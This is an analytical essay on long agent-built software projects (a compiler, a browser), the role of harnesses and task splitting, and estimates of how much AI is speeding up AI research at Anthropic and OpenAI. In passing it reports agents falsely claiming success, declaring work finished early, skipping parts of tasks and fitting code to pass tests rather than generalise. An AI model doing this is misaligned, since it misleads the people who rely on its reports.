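The agents fixed the bugs, but a person had worked out why they were stuck and how to split the job. Carlini does not say whether he first asked the agents to solve the problem themselves. They might have managed it, since comparing a new compiler with a trusted one is a standard way to find bugs. This method only works when a trusted compiler already exists.

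### How Cursor arrived at planners and workers

Lin began with a single agent. According to his longer account, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to plan a browser engine, then repeatedly told it to keep going. The model wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of the project and often reported success when it was far from finished.

He then tried many agents of equal rank that used a shared file to choose and lock tasks. Carlini used a similar arrangement, but here it failed. Agents held locks for too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents slowed to the pace of one to three. A version without locks was more robust, but the agents still avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. Carlini's agents may have done better because failing tests gave them a ready-made list of separate tasks.

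Lin's next design gave agents different roles. A *planner* decided what to deliver, and an *executor* was responsible for delivering it and assigned tasks to *workers*. A *judge* then decided whether the project needed another round. This solved many coordination problems, but each round had to wait for the slowest worker, and the plan was hard to change partway through. Lin therefore merged the planner and executor and removed the judge. The combined agent had too many jobs. It stopped at random, did work it should have delegated and declared the work finished too early.

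In the final design, a main planner is responsible for the whole project but writes no code. It can create planners for parts of the project, which can create planners of their own. Each worker completes one task on its own copy of the code, without information about the larger system, and sends a report with any concerns to the planner that requested the task. Lin removed an integrator that checked and combined everyone's work, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. He also stopped requiring every saved change to be free of errors, since one typo could stop the whole system.

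Once this system started, it ran for a week without intervention, and the planners divided up the browser themselves. But people had designed the hierarchy after watching several others fail, and they rewrote the instructions as the project went on. When Lin's team told the agents to implement the web specifications, the agents spent a lot of effort on obscure features. The agents also neglected speed until the instructions mentioned it and the harness enforced time limits. Lin blames the team's original specification for the first browser's architecture, which could not be extended into a full browser.

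In his first post, Lin concluded that the harness and models matter but the prompts matter more. He later wrote that "taste, judgement, and direction came from humans".

### Implementation or engineering

Sceptics can use both accounts to argue that people supplied the engineering judgement through the harness. Software engineers decide what counts as correct, split up the work and notice when an approach is failing. In these projects people did much of that, and the agents wrote the code. On this view, the builds show that AI can automate implementation, but a company that dismissed its engineers would lose the people who make such builds possible.

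Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework, reached a similar conclusion after studying the compiler's code and history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) describes a "competent textbook implementation" like one a strong undergraduate team might write early in a project. He found nothing novel in it. Several design choices seemed aimed at passing the tests, where a person would have built something more general, and he expects the compiler to do poorly on programs unlike those in its test suite. The compiler's reported bugs appeared to confirm this.

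Lattner calls AI coding the "automation of implementation". He argues that it works well when success is measurable, but that an engineer who invents a new way to structure a program has no test suite for the idea. Deciding what to build and how to structure it therefore becomes more important as writing code gets easier.

But Lattner's review also shows that some of the judgement came from outside Carlini's harness. The first major change to the code set up the basic architecture almost in one go, and the main parts had impressive design documents. Carlini had specified only a few features of the design. Lattner thinks the rest came from Claude's training on existing compilers, and that Claude in effect translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust. He doesn't criticize Claude for this, because he learned from GCC himself when he built the Clang compiler. He considers the project a milestone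 because the agents kept a coherent design across a whole system.

The difference between what a model learned in training and what its harness supplies matters for forecasts, because the model keeps what it learned when its developers leave, but somebody has to provide the harness. Agents could design the many conventional parts of an AI company's software from memory, but they would have less to draw on for the parts that no one outside the company has built.

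One reply to the sceptics is that people supplied very little. In Redwood Research's published experiments, Greenblatt spent one or two hours giving guidance on what to pursue, which metrics to use and what infrastructure to build on. His lowest estimate of what the agents achieved is three months of full-time work, or about 500 hours, so two hours of guidance is 0.4% of that. He also reused much of the guidance on other tasks, which suggests that it was mostly general advice rather than solutions to particular projects.

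However, the hours a person spent are a poor measure of how much their contribution mattered. Carlini may have needed only a few minutes to think of using GCC, but his agents were stuck without it. Greenblatt's figure also leaves out the time he spent building his harness and reminding the agents of their priorities. He needed the harness partly because Opus 4.5 kept skipping large parts of its tasks.

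Another reply is that good harnesses are simple. Carlini's loop is very short, and Lin made many of his improvements by removing things. If agents need only a simple harness, companies can easily give them one, and future models may need even less. But Lin also says he could not tell which simple design would work until he had tried many, so the final design does not show much of the effort that went into it.

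AI can also help to build harnesses. Lin's team used Cursor's own agents to search the logs for recurring problems. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) describes a system called Meta-Harness that automatically revised an existing harness, using its results on coding tasks as feedback. The revised version did better with all three models tested. The researchers ran the final comparison on the same tasks that Meta-Harness had used for feedback, so some of the gain may not carry over to new ones. Meta-Harness also had scores to work from, and agents already do well when they have scores. Working out why 16 agents are stuck, or foreseeing that a specification will lead to a bad architecture, is harder.

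### Separating the model from the harness

Two comparisons would help settle how much the model and the harness each contributed. Researchers could give several models the same harness, including the tests, and ask each to build a compiler. If an old model did almost as well as a new one, the harness would account for most of the result. Researchers could also give one model several harnesses, from a bare loop with a short request to everything Carlini provided. The model would account for most of the result if a new one did almost as well with the bare loop as with the full harness.

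There may be no single percentage of the improvement that we can credit to the harness. Suppose an old model finishes 5% of builds with a bare loop and 10% with a full harness, while a new model finishes 15% with the loop and 60% with the harness. Together, the new model and the harness add 55 percentage points. The harness alone adds 5 and the new model alone adds 10, so the other 40 come from combining them. The harness's contribution is therefore 5 points if we add it before the new model and 45 if we add it after.

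A third version of the experiment would be more useful for forecasts of an Automated Coder. Researchers would give the new model only the target and let it write its own tests, divide the work and revise its harness when it got stuck. If it still finished 60% of builds, it would not matter much that people had supplied these things before.

Nobody has published this set of comparisons for a large build. Carlini's results with earlier models come closest to the first comparison. They improved with each model, but he does not say that he kept the harness the same. He added tests in response to mistakes, so Opus 4.6 may have had a better harness. The GCC test alone can't explain the improvement, because he wrote it for Linux, and Opus 4.5 had failed on every large real project, not just Linux.

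Lin's experience suggests that both the model and the harness matter. He found that GPT-5.2 stayed focused on very long tasks, whereas Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts. He also got much further with planners and workers than with agents of equal status. The Fermat agents also needed a more suitable platform. But these observations were made during development, when people could have changed several things at once.

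Researchers have made more careful comparisons on smaller tasks. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses, then repeated the runs unchanged. Switching harnesses changed the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning the same harness. No harness was consistently best, and where the data could bound the difference between harnesses, it was at most 2 to 5 percentage points. But the open-source harness OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind with one model and 14 points ahead with another.

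METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) also found little benefit from specialised harnesses. It tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and neither model had a longer time horizon there than in METR's default harnesses. One of the default harnesses just lets the agent act, see the result and act again.

Other studies found larger differences. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that Claude beat GPT in one harness but lost to it in three others, by as much as 30 points. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models on a benchmark. *Position* (2026) argues that a coding score therefore describes the model and harness together, and that leaderboards should require details of both.

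A harness can matter much more when the model runs short of context. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave a model a 20,480-token context window and eight minutes for each of 169 coding tasks. The model completed 43 tasks with the ordinary harness and 72 with one that shortened old tool results and responded to repeated or stalled work. The modified harness also helped three other models without retuning.

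Agents in a build that lasts weeks always have this problem, because the project produces far more text than a model can take in at once. Lewis's result may therefore be a better guide to large builds than comparisons on tasks that fit comfortably within that limit. It is also consistent with Greenblatt's view that harnesses matter most for very large tasks.

None of these studies fully tests the sceptics' argument. They mainly compare ways of giving a model its instructions, tools and memory, while the task and the criteria for success come from the benchmark. Carlini's most important contributions were the tests and the way he divided up Linux. A study that gives every harness the same tasks and scoring cannot show how well agents would have done without that kind of help.

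### Can agents do a long project as many short ones?

Dividing the work may have helped the agents more than any particular set of tools did. Cotra suggests in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that many projects that take months are really collections of tasks that take a few weeks each.

Cotra argues that an hour of debugging is hard to divide among people because each step depends on what the programmer has just seen. A simple browser game takes about a day to write and has recognisable parts, but someone working on the graphics will keep having to change the game logic. Month-long projects are easier to divide, and companies nearly always divide projects that take years. Cotra thinks a mathematician's year-long struggle with a hard conjecture may be one of the few year-long tasks that can't easily be divided.

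If this is broadly right, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make progress on a project of any size. Some would spend their 80 hours planning and assigning work, others would carry it out, and all of them would keep records good enough that no agent had to understand the whole project.

Cotra doubts that splitting a large project into short tasks for agents would fully work. People on a large project benefit from a general sense of it that they never completely write down. Splitting a six-month project into pieces that workers could do without that knowledge might take two months, in which case agents limited to 80-hour tasks could not do it. But agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could keep far more detailed records than any human team, and she thinks the approach might work for a surprisingly large class of software.

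Steve Newman is more sceptical. He co-founded the start-up whose product became Google Docs and later founded the log-analysis company Scalyr. In *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, published in Second Thoughts, he argues that an engineer who finishes one part of a project also learns something about the rest. Twenty small lessons might lead the engineer to rethink the whole approach. If each part goes to a separate agent that then loses its memory, nobody puts the lessons together.

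Newman compares his two companies. Three people built the first version of Google Docs in about four months, roughly one person-year of work. They could keep the whole system in their heads and fix problems as they came up. Scalyr took about 100 person-years. Its engineers had to find a pattern in a month of faults and make one change that would prevent a whole category of them. After losing their largest customer, they also had to choose a new direction and plan several years of changes. Newman says the habits that worked on the first project would often have been harmful on the second.

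He therefore doubts that an agent able to manage a one-year project could manage a project of any size, and thinks software engineering won't be fully automated until AI can lead projects of at least 100 person-years. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* makes the related point that METR's tasks tend to be self-contained, whereas real tasks come bundled together and need outside context.

The builds give some support to both sides. Agents have completed projects far larger than one agent could remember, and notes and reports were enough to keep those projects going. When Lin had the browser reorganised into separate packages, the code was badly broken at first, but the agents got it working again within a few days. But agents often produced duplicate code, and Carlini's compiler became hard to change without breaking something. We would expect such problems if no agent understood the whole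 project well. None of the builds has yet lasted long enough to test what Newman learned at Scalyr.

### Delegation as an explanation for the builds

A reader of Greenblatt's post proposed measuring a project's difficulty by imagining an unlimited supply of people who can each work on it for only a fixed time. The measure is the shortest time that would still let them finish. A novel might be almost impossible to write this way if each writer had only an hour. But copying an existing program would be fairly easy even if each person had a few days, because each newcomer could pick a failing test, see what the original program does, write the missing code and run the other tests.

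By this measure, Greenblatt's months-long software tasks might be only a few days or a week long. The reader expected a team working this way to make many mistakes that the tests didn't cover and to write hard-to-maintain code, which is roughly what agents do. On this view, the agents succeeded partly because the projects were easy to delegate, not only because they were trained on automatically scored tasks.

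The Linux episode fits this explanation. The agents could already check their work, since the kernel either compiled and worked or it didn't, but they made little progress until Carlini split the job. The episode doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the job, because using GCC also gave the agents better feedback by showing which files were at fault.

Greenblatt broadly agreed with the reader, but added a limit of about 100 times the labour a task would normally need. Without a limit, the team could waste enormous amounts of work and still count as successful. He also said that agents may become better than people at working in relays. They can already take in a complicated written account of a project very quickly, so an agent may get more done in a week than a new person who has to learn the project first.

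Cotra describes another measure, proposed by Tom, a colleague at METR, which is the calendar time a large team would need. Ordinary time horizons count one person's hours, which Kwa calls serial human labour in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*.

The time a task takes one person and the time it takes a team are almost the same for short tasks but can be very different for long ones. Suppose one person would need 2,000 hours, about a working year, either to translate a large program or to prove a difficult theorem. A big team might translate the program in 80 hours but save almost no time on the theorem. The theorem would then be about 25 times as hard as the translation when measured by team time, but equally hard when measured by one person's time.

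Measuring projects in team time could also change how fast AI appears to improve. Suppose projects that take one person 20, 200 and 2,000 hours would take a team 20, 40 and 80 hours. If the longest project agents can do grows from 20 to 80 hours in team time, it doubles twice, but in one person's time it grows a hundredfold, which is between six and seven doublings. Steady improvement in team time would then look like a sudden acceleration in one person's time. Cotra notes that if Tom is right, the usual measure should start to accelerate at about the project lengths agents had reached in early 2026.

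Measuring team time directly would be expensive because researchers would have to pay whole teams and try different ways of organising them. METR already finds it hard to get enough timings from individuals.

### What this implies for research

Research is often harder to divide, because the result of one experiment affects the choice of the next. Twenty agents can finish 20 unrelated one-day experiments in a day, but if each experiment depends on the previous result, the work takes 20 days however many agents are available. Handing over the work also carries more risk. If an agent has a 5% chance at each step of misunderstanding the result and leading the project astray, only 36% of projects will get through 20 steps without such a mistake.

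Cotra's hypothesis implies that agents will be able to do months-long research projects fairly soon after they can reliably do two-week ones, if they can also plan and divide the work. Newman's view is less encouraging, because what researchers learn from failed experiments is often more useful than the code they wrote to run them. Agents would need to accumulate that understanding, and practice on short projects might not teach them how.

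But AI research may not be a good example of Newman's very large projects. A language-model researcher replied to him in a comment on Second Thoughts that the average research project takes about three or four months and that even major ones rarely take more than nine. The commenter thought even the best-known longer projects were easy to divide, and that AI research was therefore unusually easy to automate compared with software engineering as a whole. This may well be right about individual projects, but a company also has to decide which projects to start and combine their results, and that work continues for years.

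If easy delegation explains much of the builds' success, agents should help most with research made up of many separate pieces, such as testing hundreds of small changes or rewriting old experiments. More training on automatically scored tasks would help less with other research than the builds suggest. The reader who proposed this explanation expected people to stay closely involved until later in the process, but also thought agents with fairly short horizons could have a large effect. Greenblatt agrees that even a one-week horizon on the stricter measure could speed up AI research a lot, because companies could use so much more labour, but he is very unsure how much research they could divide this way.

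His own research task is some evidence for the delegation view. The agents made at most about a week's worth of progress on it, which is close to the reader's estimate of their real horizon on the software projects. Both figures are rough guesses, so the match could be a coincidence.

Better harnesses alone may not make up the difference. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on long AI research and development tasks, each in three harness settings. When the researchers counted the best of three attempts, changing the harness altered no model's score by more than 0.035 and left the models' ranking unchanged. Averages over the three attempts changed more, by up to 0.055 for Kimi K2.7 Code, so a suitable harness mainly made good results more consistent. However, all the settings used general-purpose coding harnesses, and none had an equivalent of Carlini's GCC test, which he designed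 for a particular problem after seeing where the agents were stuck.

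## From automated coding to faster AI research

Even if agents could write any code an AI company wanted, instantly and for free, research would still take time, because someone has to think of an experiment, find the chips to run it, wait for the result and work out what it means. OpenAI's September description of its own research process adds steps such as writing evaluations, catching bugs and fitting a successful idea into the main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the others. As agents take over more of the work, researchers will spend more of their time on the tasks agents do worst.

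Say a researcher spends ten days on a project, five of them writing code. If coding takes no time, the researcher finishes in five days and can do twice as many projects. If agents instead make coding eight times as fast, the project takes about 5.6 days, a speed-up of 1.8.

But when code takes so little effort to produce, the researcher might do the project differently. They could test an idea on fifty small models instead of spending a day thinking about which version to try, and have a new program do much of the analysis. The speed-up could then be larger. Estimates of how much AI speeds up research therefore depend on how far extra code can make up for shortages of other research inputs.

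### Kwa's model

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. In July Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used a standard economic model to estimate what this means for research:

research output = code^β × everything else^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, and "everything else" includes thinking, writing and running experiments. If code output rises M-fold and the rest stays the same, research output rises by a factor of M^β. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable. With M = 8, research output rises by a factor of about 2.8. He calls this factor *researcher uplift*, meaning AI is as useful as making every researcher 2.8 times as fast at everything.

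The result depends a good deal on β, the share of researchers' time that coding took. The uplift would be 1.9 if β were 30% and 4.3 if it were 70%. The uplift exceeds 2 only if β is more than a third.

In the ten-day project, by contrast, other work is a strict bottleneck. Each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, so extra code adds nothing without more of the other work. Research output can then rise by at most a factor of 1/(1 − β), however fast coding gets. If coding originally took half the time (β = 0.5), the limit is a factor of 2.

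With Anthropic's current figures, the two assumptions give fairly similar estimates of uplift, 2.8 and at most 2. But if agents raised code output 100-fold, Kwa's formula would give an uplift of 10, while the bottleneck would still limit it to 2. So the better agents get at builds, the more forecasts of research speed depend on which assumption is right.

Economists describe the difference with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 0 for a strict bottleneck and 1 in Kwa's formula. Kwa argues that Anthropic's figures rule out 0. Under a strict bottleneck, researchers who had spent half their time coding could use at most twice as much code as before, so they would have no reason to write eight times as much.

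He also finds that the estimate hardly changes across a wide range of elasticities. At an elasticity of 0.5, an eightfold rise in code implies that coding has become 23 times as fast and that researchers now spend only 17% of their time on it. They spend the time they save on other work, and the uplift is 2.75. At 3, code substitutes so well for other work that researchers spend 95% of their time on it, but coding is only about four times as fast, and the uplift is 3.07. Anthropic could tell which case is closer to the truth by measuring how much time its researchers now spend coding.

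This stability is partly luck, because the effects of a different elasticity nearly cancel when code output has risen about sevenfold or eightfold. If it had risen 20-fold, the same model would give an uplift of 4.5 with an elasticity of 1 and 3.4 with an elasticity of 0.5. Kwa thought Anthropic's code output might already have risen more than tenfold by the end of June, so later estimates will require more information about how researchers use their time.

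The argument against a strict bottleneck assumes that researchers write code only when it is the best use of their time. Someone who believes in the bottleneck can instead conclude from the same figure that most of the new code contributes little to research. Kwa gives examples from METR, where people have had AI draw diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on one another and redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. They would never have written that code by hand. Some researchers may also write more code because it has become more fun.

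AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial of AI coding tools, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the true factor at Anthropic is 1.83, Kwa's rough central estimate, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4-fold. With this correction, a version of the model in which AI helps less with the code that matters most gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1, compared with 2.3 to 2.7 without it.

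Kwa concludes that the uplift from coding agents alone is probably above 2 and perhaps about 2.5. The assumptions and conclusion are his own, and others at METR disagree. His colleague Nate Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single metric. Combining moderate versions of the objections brings the estimate below 2. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it is nearly worthless, useful code output has risen about 2.7-fold, and the basic formula gives an uplift of 1.6.

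### From faster researchers to faster progress

AI progress also depends on computing power, so it speeds up by less than the researchers do. Kwa uses Greenblatt's formula, in which the pace of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays the same, a researcher uplift of 2.8 makes progress about 1.8 times as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to speed up labour to double the overall pace of progress. Some progress comes from training on more chips, which AI assistance does not speed up, so better methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or 4 to 9 times. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, so Cotra thinks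 the required speed-up in labour may be about 10 times after several months of faster progress.

Anthropic's estimate was much higher. Its staff had reported a fourfold gain in output in March, and the company said that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt rejects this estimate, arguing that making researchers 40 times as fast would do far more than double progress. Greenblatt estimates that making them about 5 times as fast would be enough to double it.

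| Estimate | Labour speed-up that would double AI progress |
|---|---|
| Kwa, using Greenblatt's formula | 3.5 |
| Greenblatt, for Redwood Research | about 5 |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Greenblatt understands it | about 8 |
| Cotra | 4 to 9 at first, perhaps 10 by now |
| Anthropic, as Greenblatt interprets it | about 40 |

The highest estimate is more than ten times the lowest, so even a perfect measurement of how much AI helps researchers would leave the pace of progress uncertain.

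### Trials and surveys of coding uplift

The measurements are far from perfect. The most reliable way to measure coding uplift is to decide at random which tasks people may use AI for, then compare how long the tasks take. When METR did this with open-source developers in early 2025, AI made them about 20% slower, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to inexperience with AI, which is no longer a problem at Anthropic.

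By 2026 METR could no longer run the trial properly. In METR's February 2026 update, 30% to 50% of developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed tasks on which AI probably helped a lot, and METR thinks its new estimate is likely to be too low. The trial probably also missed the people who use AI most.

Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people to judge their own productivity. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported change in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed overstates value when AI encourages people to do things they would otherwise have skipped. An engineer who makes a chart in one hour instead of ten works ten times as fast but gains little if nobody needed the chart.

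Survey respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. The 2025 figure looks doubtful because METR's trial found a slowdown at about that time, although the survey covered a wider range of work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, which METR treats as a tentative reason to doubt the size of the other respondents' estimates.

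Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. Their median answer was 4 in March, and Cotra says they now informally report about 12. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report, for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. METR also pointed to its own research on how badly people estimate such effects.

All the surveys suggest that coding uplift is growing, but we can't determine its size from them. Under Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2 would speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.5 and an uplift of 12 by a factor of 3.9.

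### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment avoided this problem by measuring the pace of progress directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no other compensation.

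METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Scores on the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

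Including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

The choice of starting date can matter even more when there is little data. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses figures that Anthropic published in the spring. Growth had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, but by 4.28 if it began with Opus 4.6, only two months before the last model. METR had a full year of results after its starting date, so a single unusually good model is less likely to explain its estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the public models alone could fit a one-off jump followed by growth at the old rate. Anthropic's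 unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI assistance alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. If the true figure is closer to 1.4, AI assistance alone would have made progress about 1.3 times as fast.

This attribution is harder to check than the acceleration itself. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but better training methods could also have contributed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress on its index became 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared and companies turned to reinforcement learning. AI agents could do very little research then, so the rate of progress can nearly double for other reasons. METR thinks factors other than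 AI probably also contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. The passages that Anthropic redacted include METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit now.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and said it was removing details that might help other developers speed up. Outsiders cannot see the key intermediate measures, the estimates of progress in algorithms or most of what METR learned about bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also says that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives it a reason to be gentle with Anthropic. But the result is more convincing because it surprised the people involved. METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

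The assessment also bears on Kwa's disagreement with the bottleneck view. If free coding can at most double researchers' output, Greenblatt's formula implies that progress can be at most about 1.5 times as fast. METR's central estimates suggest that AI contributes a factor of about 1.7, which exceeds that limit, but the lower estimate of 1.3 does not. Even 1.7 would not refute the bottleneck view, because AI also helps researchers with work other than coding. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

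METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". The index measures performance only on well-specified tasks. If progress on messier work has been slower, overall progress has sped up by less than METR's figure.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI could plausibly be the reason. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, read it and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

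Anthropic was more cautious. Cotra quotes its securities filing from the same week as METR's assessment, which said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress, Anthropic could meet the threshold before its current models had doubled its pace. An announcement that it had met the threshold would therefore only weakly confirm METR's measurement.

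Anthropic's private estimate of how much AI had sped up research was closer to a factor of 2 than its public statements suggested. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the factor just below 2 and called it plausible that it had exceeded 2, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models might already have passed the early warning threshold.

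These estimates are so close to 2 that measurement error could put the true figure on either side. Whether the factor will keep rising matters far more for forecasting than whether it was 1.9 or 2.1.

### What agents do inside the companies

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks AI's share of the company's research. In August Claude led about 26% of it, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. An article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), adds that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but ran none of the measured tasks entirely alone.

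To get these figures, Anthropic gathered about 15,000 tasks from its work records and sorted them into a hierarchy. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. Because Claude did the rating, the results could contain errors that human raters would not make. The ratings also measure who does the work rather than its quality.

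OpenAI's data come closer to measuring results. *The jagged frontier*, OpenAI's second report on its own research, published in November, shows that the agents' unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

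Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, which could have raised the success rate even if the agents had stayed the same. Agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks but 25% of tasks on inference code. If these were the only two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from a fifth of the total to two fifths, overall success would rise from 36% to 47%. The published figures don't show how much of the real increase came from such changes. Researchers still get more out of agents by learning what agents are good at, but that improvement will stop once researchers have delegated all the suitable tasks.

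In October, each researcher had agents running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's compute had grown too, so agents may not account for all of the increase. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help have fallen, and several teams report that fewer researchers come to their help sessions. One of those teams has stopped holding sessions so that it can work on other improvements. Agents seem to have removed at least one modest delay, the wait for technical help.

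People still supplied much of the judgement. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' choices and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. They said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. If they are right, agents have begun to contribute to the part of research that, on the bottleneck view, stays fixed. But this claim comes from interviews, and outsiders can't tell how much the agents contributed or how important the insights were.

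OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. The question resembles the test for AI R&D parity, which compares losing the researchers with losing the AI. By this measure OpenAI is well short of parity, although the answers are a rough guide because the question was hypothetical and put colleagues' jobs at stake.

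### What the builds still add

METR's assessment is stronger evidence than any compiler build on whether AI is already speeding up AI research. A build shows that agents can produce a lot of code, but estimating the effect on progress also requires Kwa's model, a value for β and an assumption about compute. METR measured progress itself and worked backwards to the cause. Someone who has read its assessment should hardly change their estimate of the current speed-up after learning of Carlini's compiler.

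The builds are more informative about what happens when people stop intervening. METR measured what researchers achieve with AI, and AI could speed them up a lot even if one essential task still needed a person. OpenAI's agents finish many tasks alone, but researchers choose the tasks and use the results. Cursor's agents worked on a browser for a week without anyone intervening. They ran into problems, such as duplicated code and an architecture they could not extend, that might never have appeared if researchers had been correcting the agents every few hours.

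Outsiders can also inspect several of the builds. Lattner read the compiler's code and history and concluded that parts of the design were aimed at passing its tests. People outside Anthropic can't inspect the code behind Kwa's eightfold increase, so they can only guess at its quality and length.

Public builds could reduce some of that guesswork. Bun's agents turned about 535,000 lines of Zig into roughly a million lines of Rust that did the same job, or about 1.9 times as many. This is close to Kwa's central guess that AI makes code 1.83 times as long, but Zig and Rust need different numbers of lines for the same task, so the match may mean little. A better test would compare programs that people and agents wrote in the same language from the same specification.

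Repeating a build with each new model would also let outsiders roughly check the companies' claims. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, the largest project its agents can finish should grow faster than it did before October 2025, and the cost of finishing a given project should fall faster. However, outsiders can only test released models, and METR's estimate depends partly on models Anthropic has not released.

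## How forecasters have changed their dates

Several forecasters brought their dates forward twice in 2026. The first round came between February and April, soon after agents had written the browser and the compiler. The second came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic.

| Revision | Forecaster | Milestone | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Ajeya Cotra | full automation of AI research by the end of 2026 | 10% in January, later less sure | 10% |
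| April | Ryan Greenblatt | full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | about 15% | about 26% |
| April | Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated Coder, median date | late 2029 | mid 2028 |
| April | Eli Lifland | Automated Coder, median date | early 2032 | mid 2030 |
| November | Daniel Kokotajlo | superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 | likely in 2027 |

### What moved the dates in the spring

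In August 2025, before any of the builds, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, thought progress that year had been only somewhat faster than usual. He had seen good arguments for a very fast year, in which METR's time horizons might have reached eight hours by that summer, but GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours. He expected slightly slower progress in 2026.

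By April he expected 2026 to be a good deal faster than 2025. In his post for Redwood Research he put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at "a bit below 30%", up from around 15%. He explains in a footnote that the 30% is for AI R&D parity, a weaker milestone, and that his figure for full automation is perhaps 26%. The old 15% was for full automation, so his odds rose from about 0.18 to 0.35, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.0 for all his evidence together.

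The large software projects, including Carlini's compiler, were only one of his reasons, along with stronger models and more training compute. He does not say how much each reason counted. If the projects accounted for half of the update on a log-odds scale, they multiplied his odds by about 1.4, which alone would have raised his probability from 15% to 20%.

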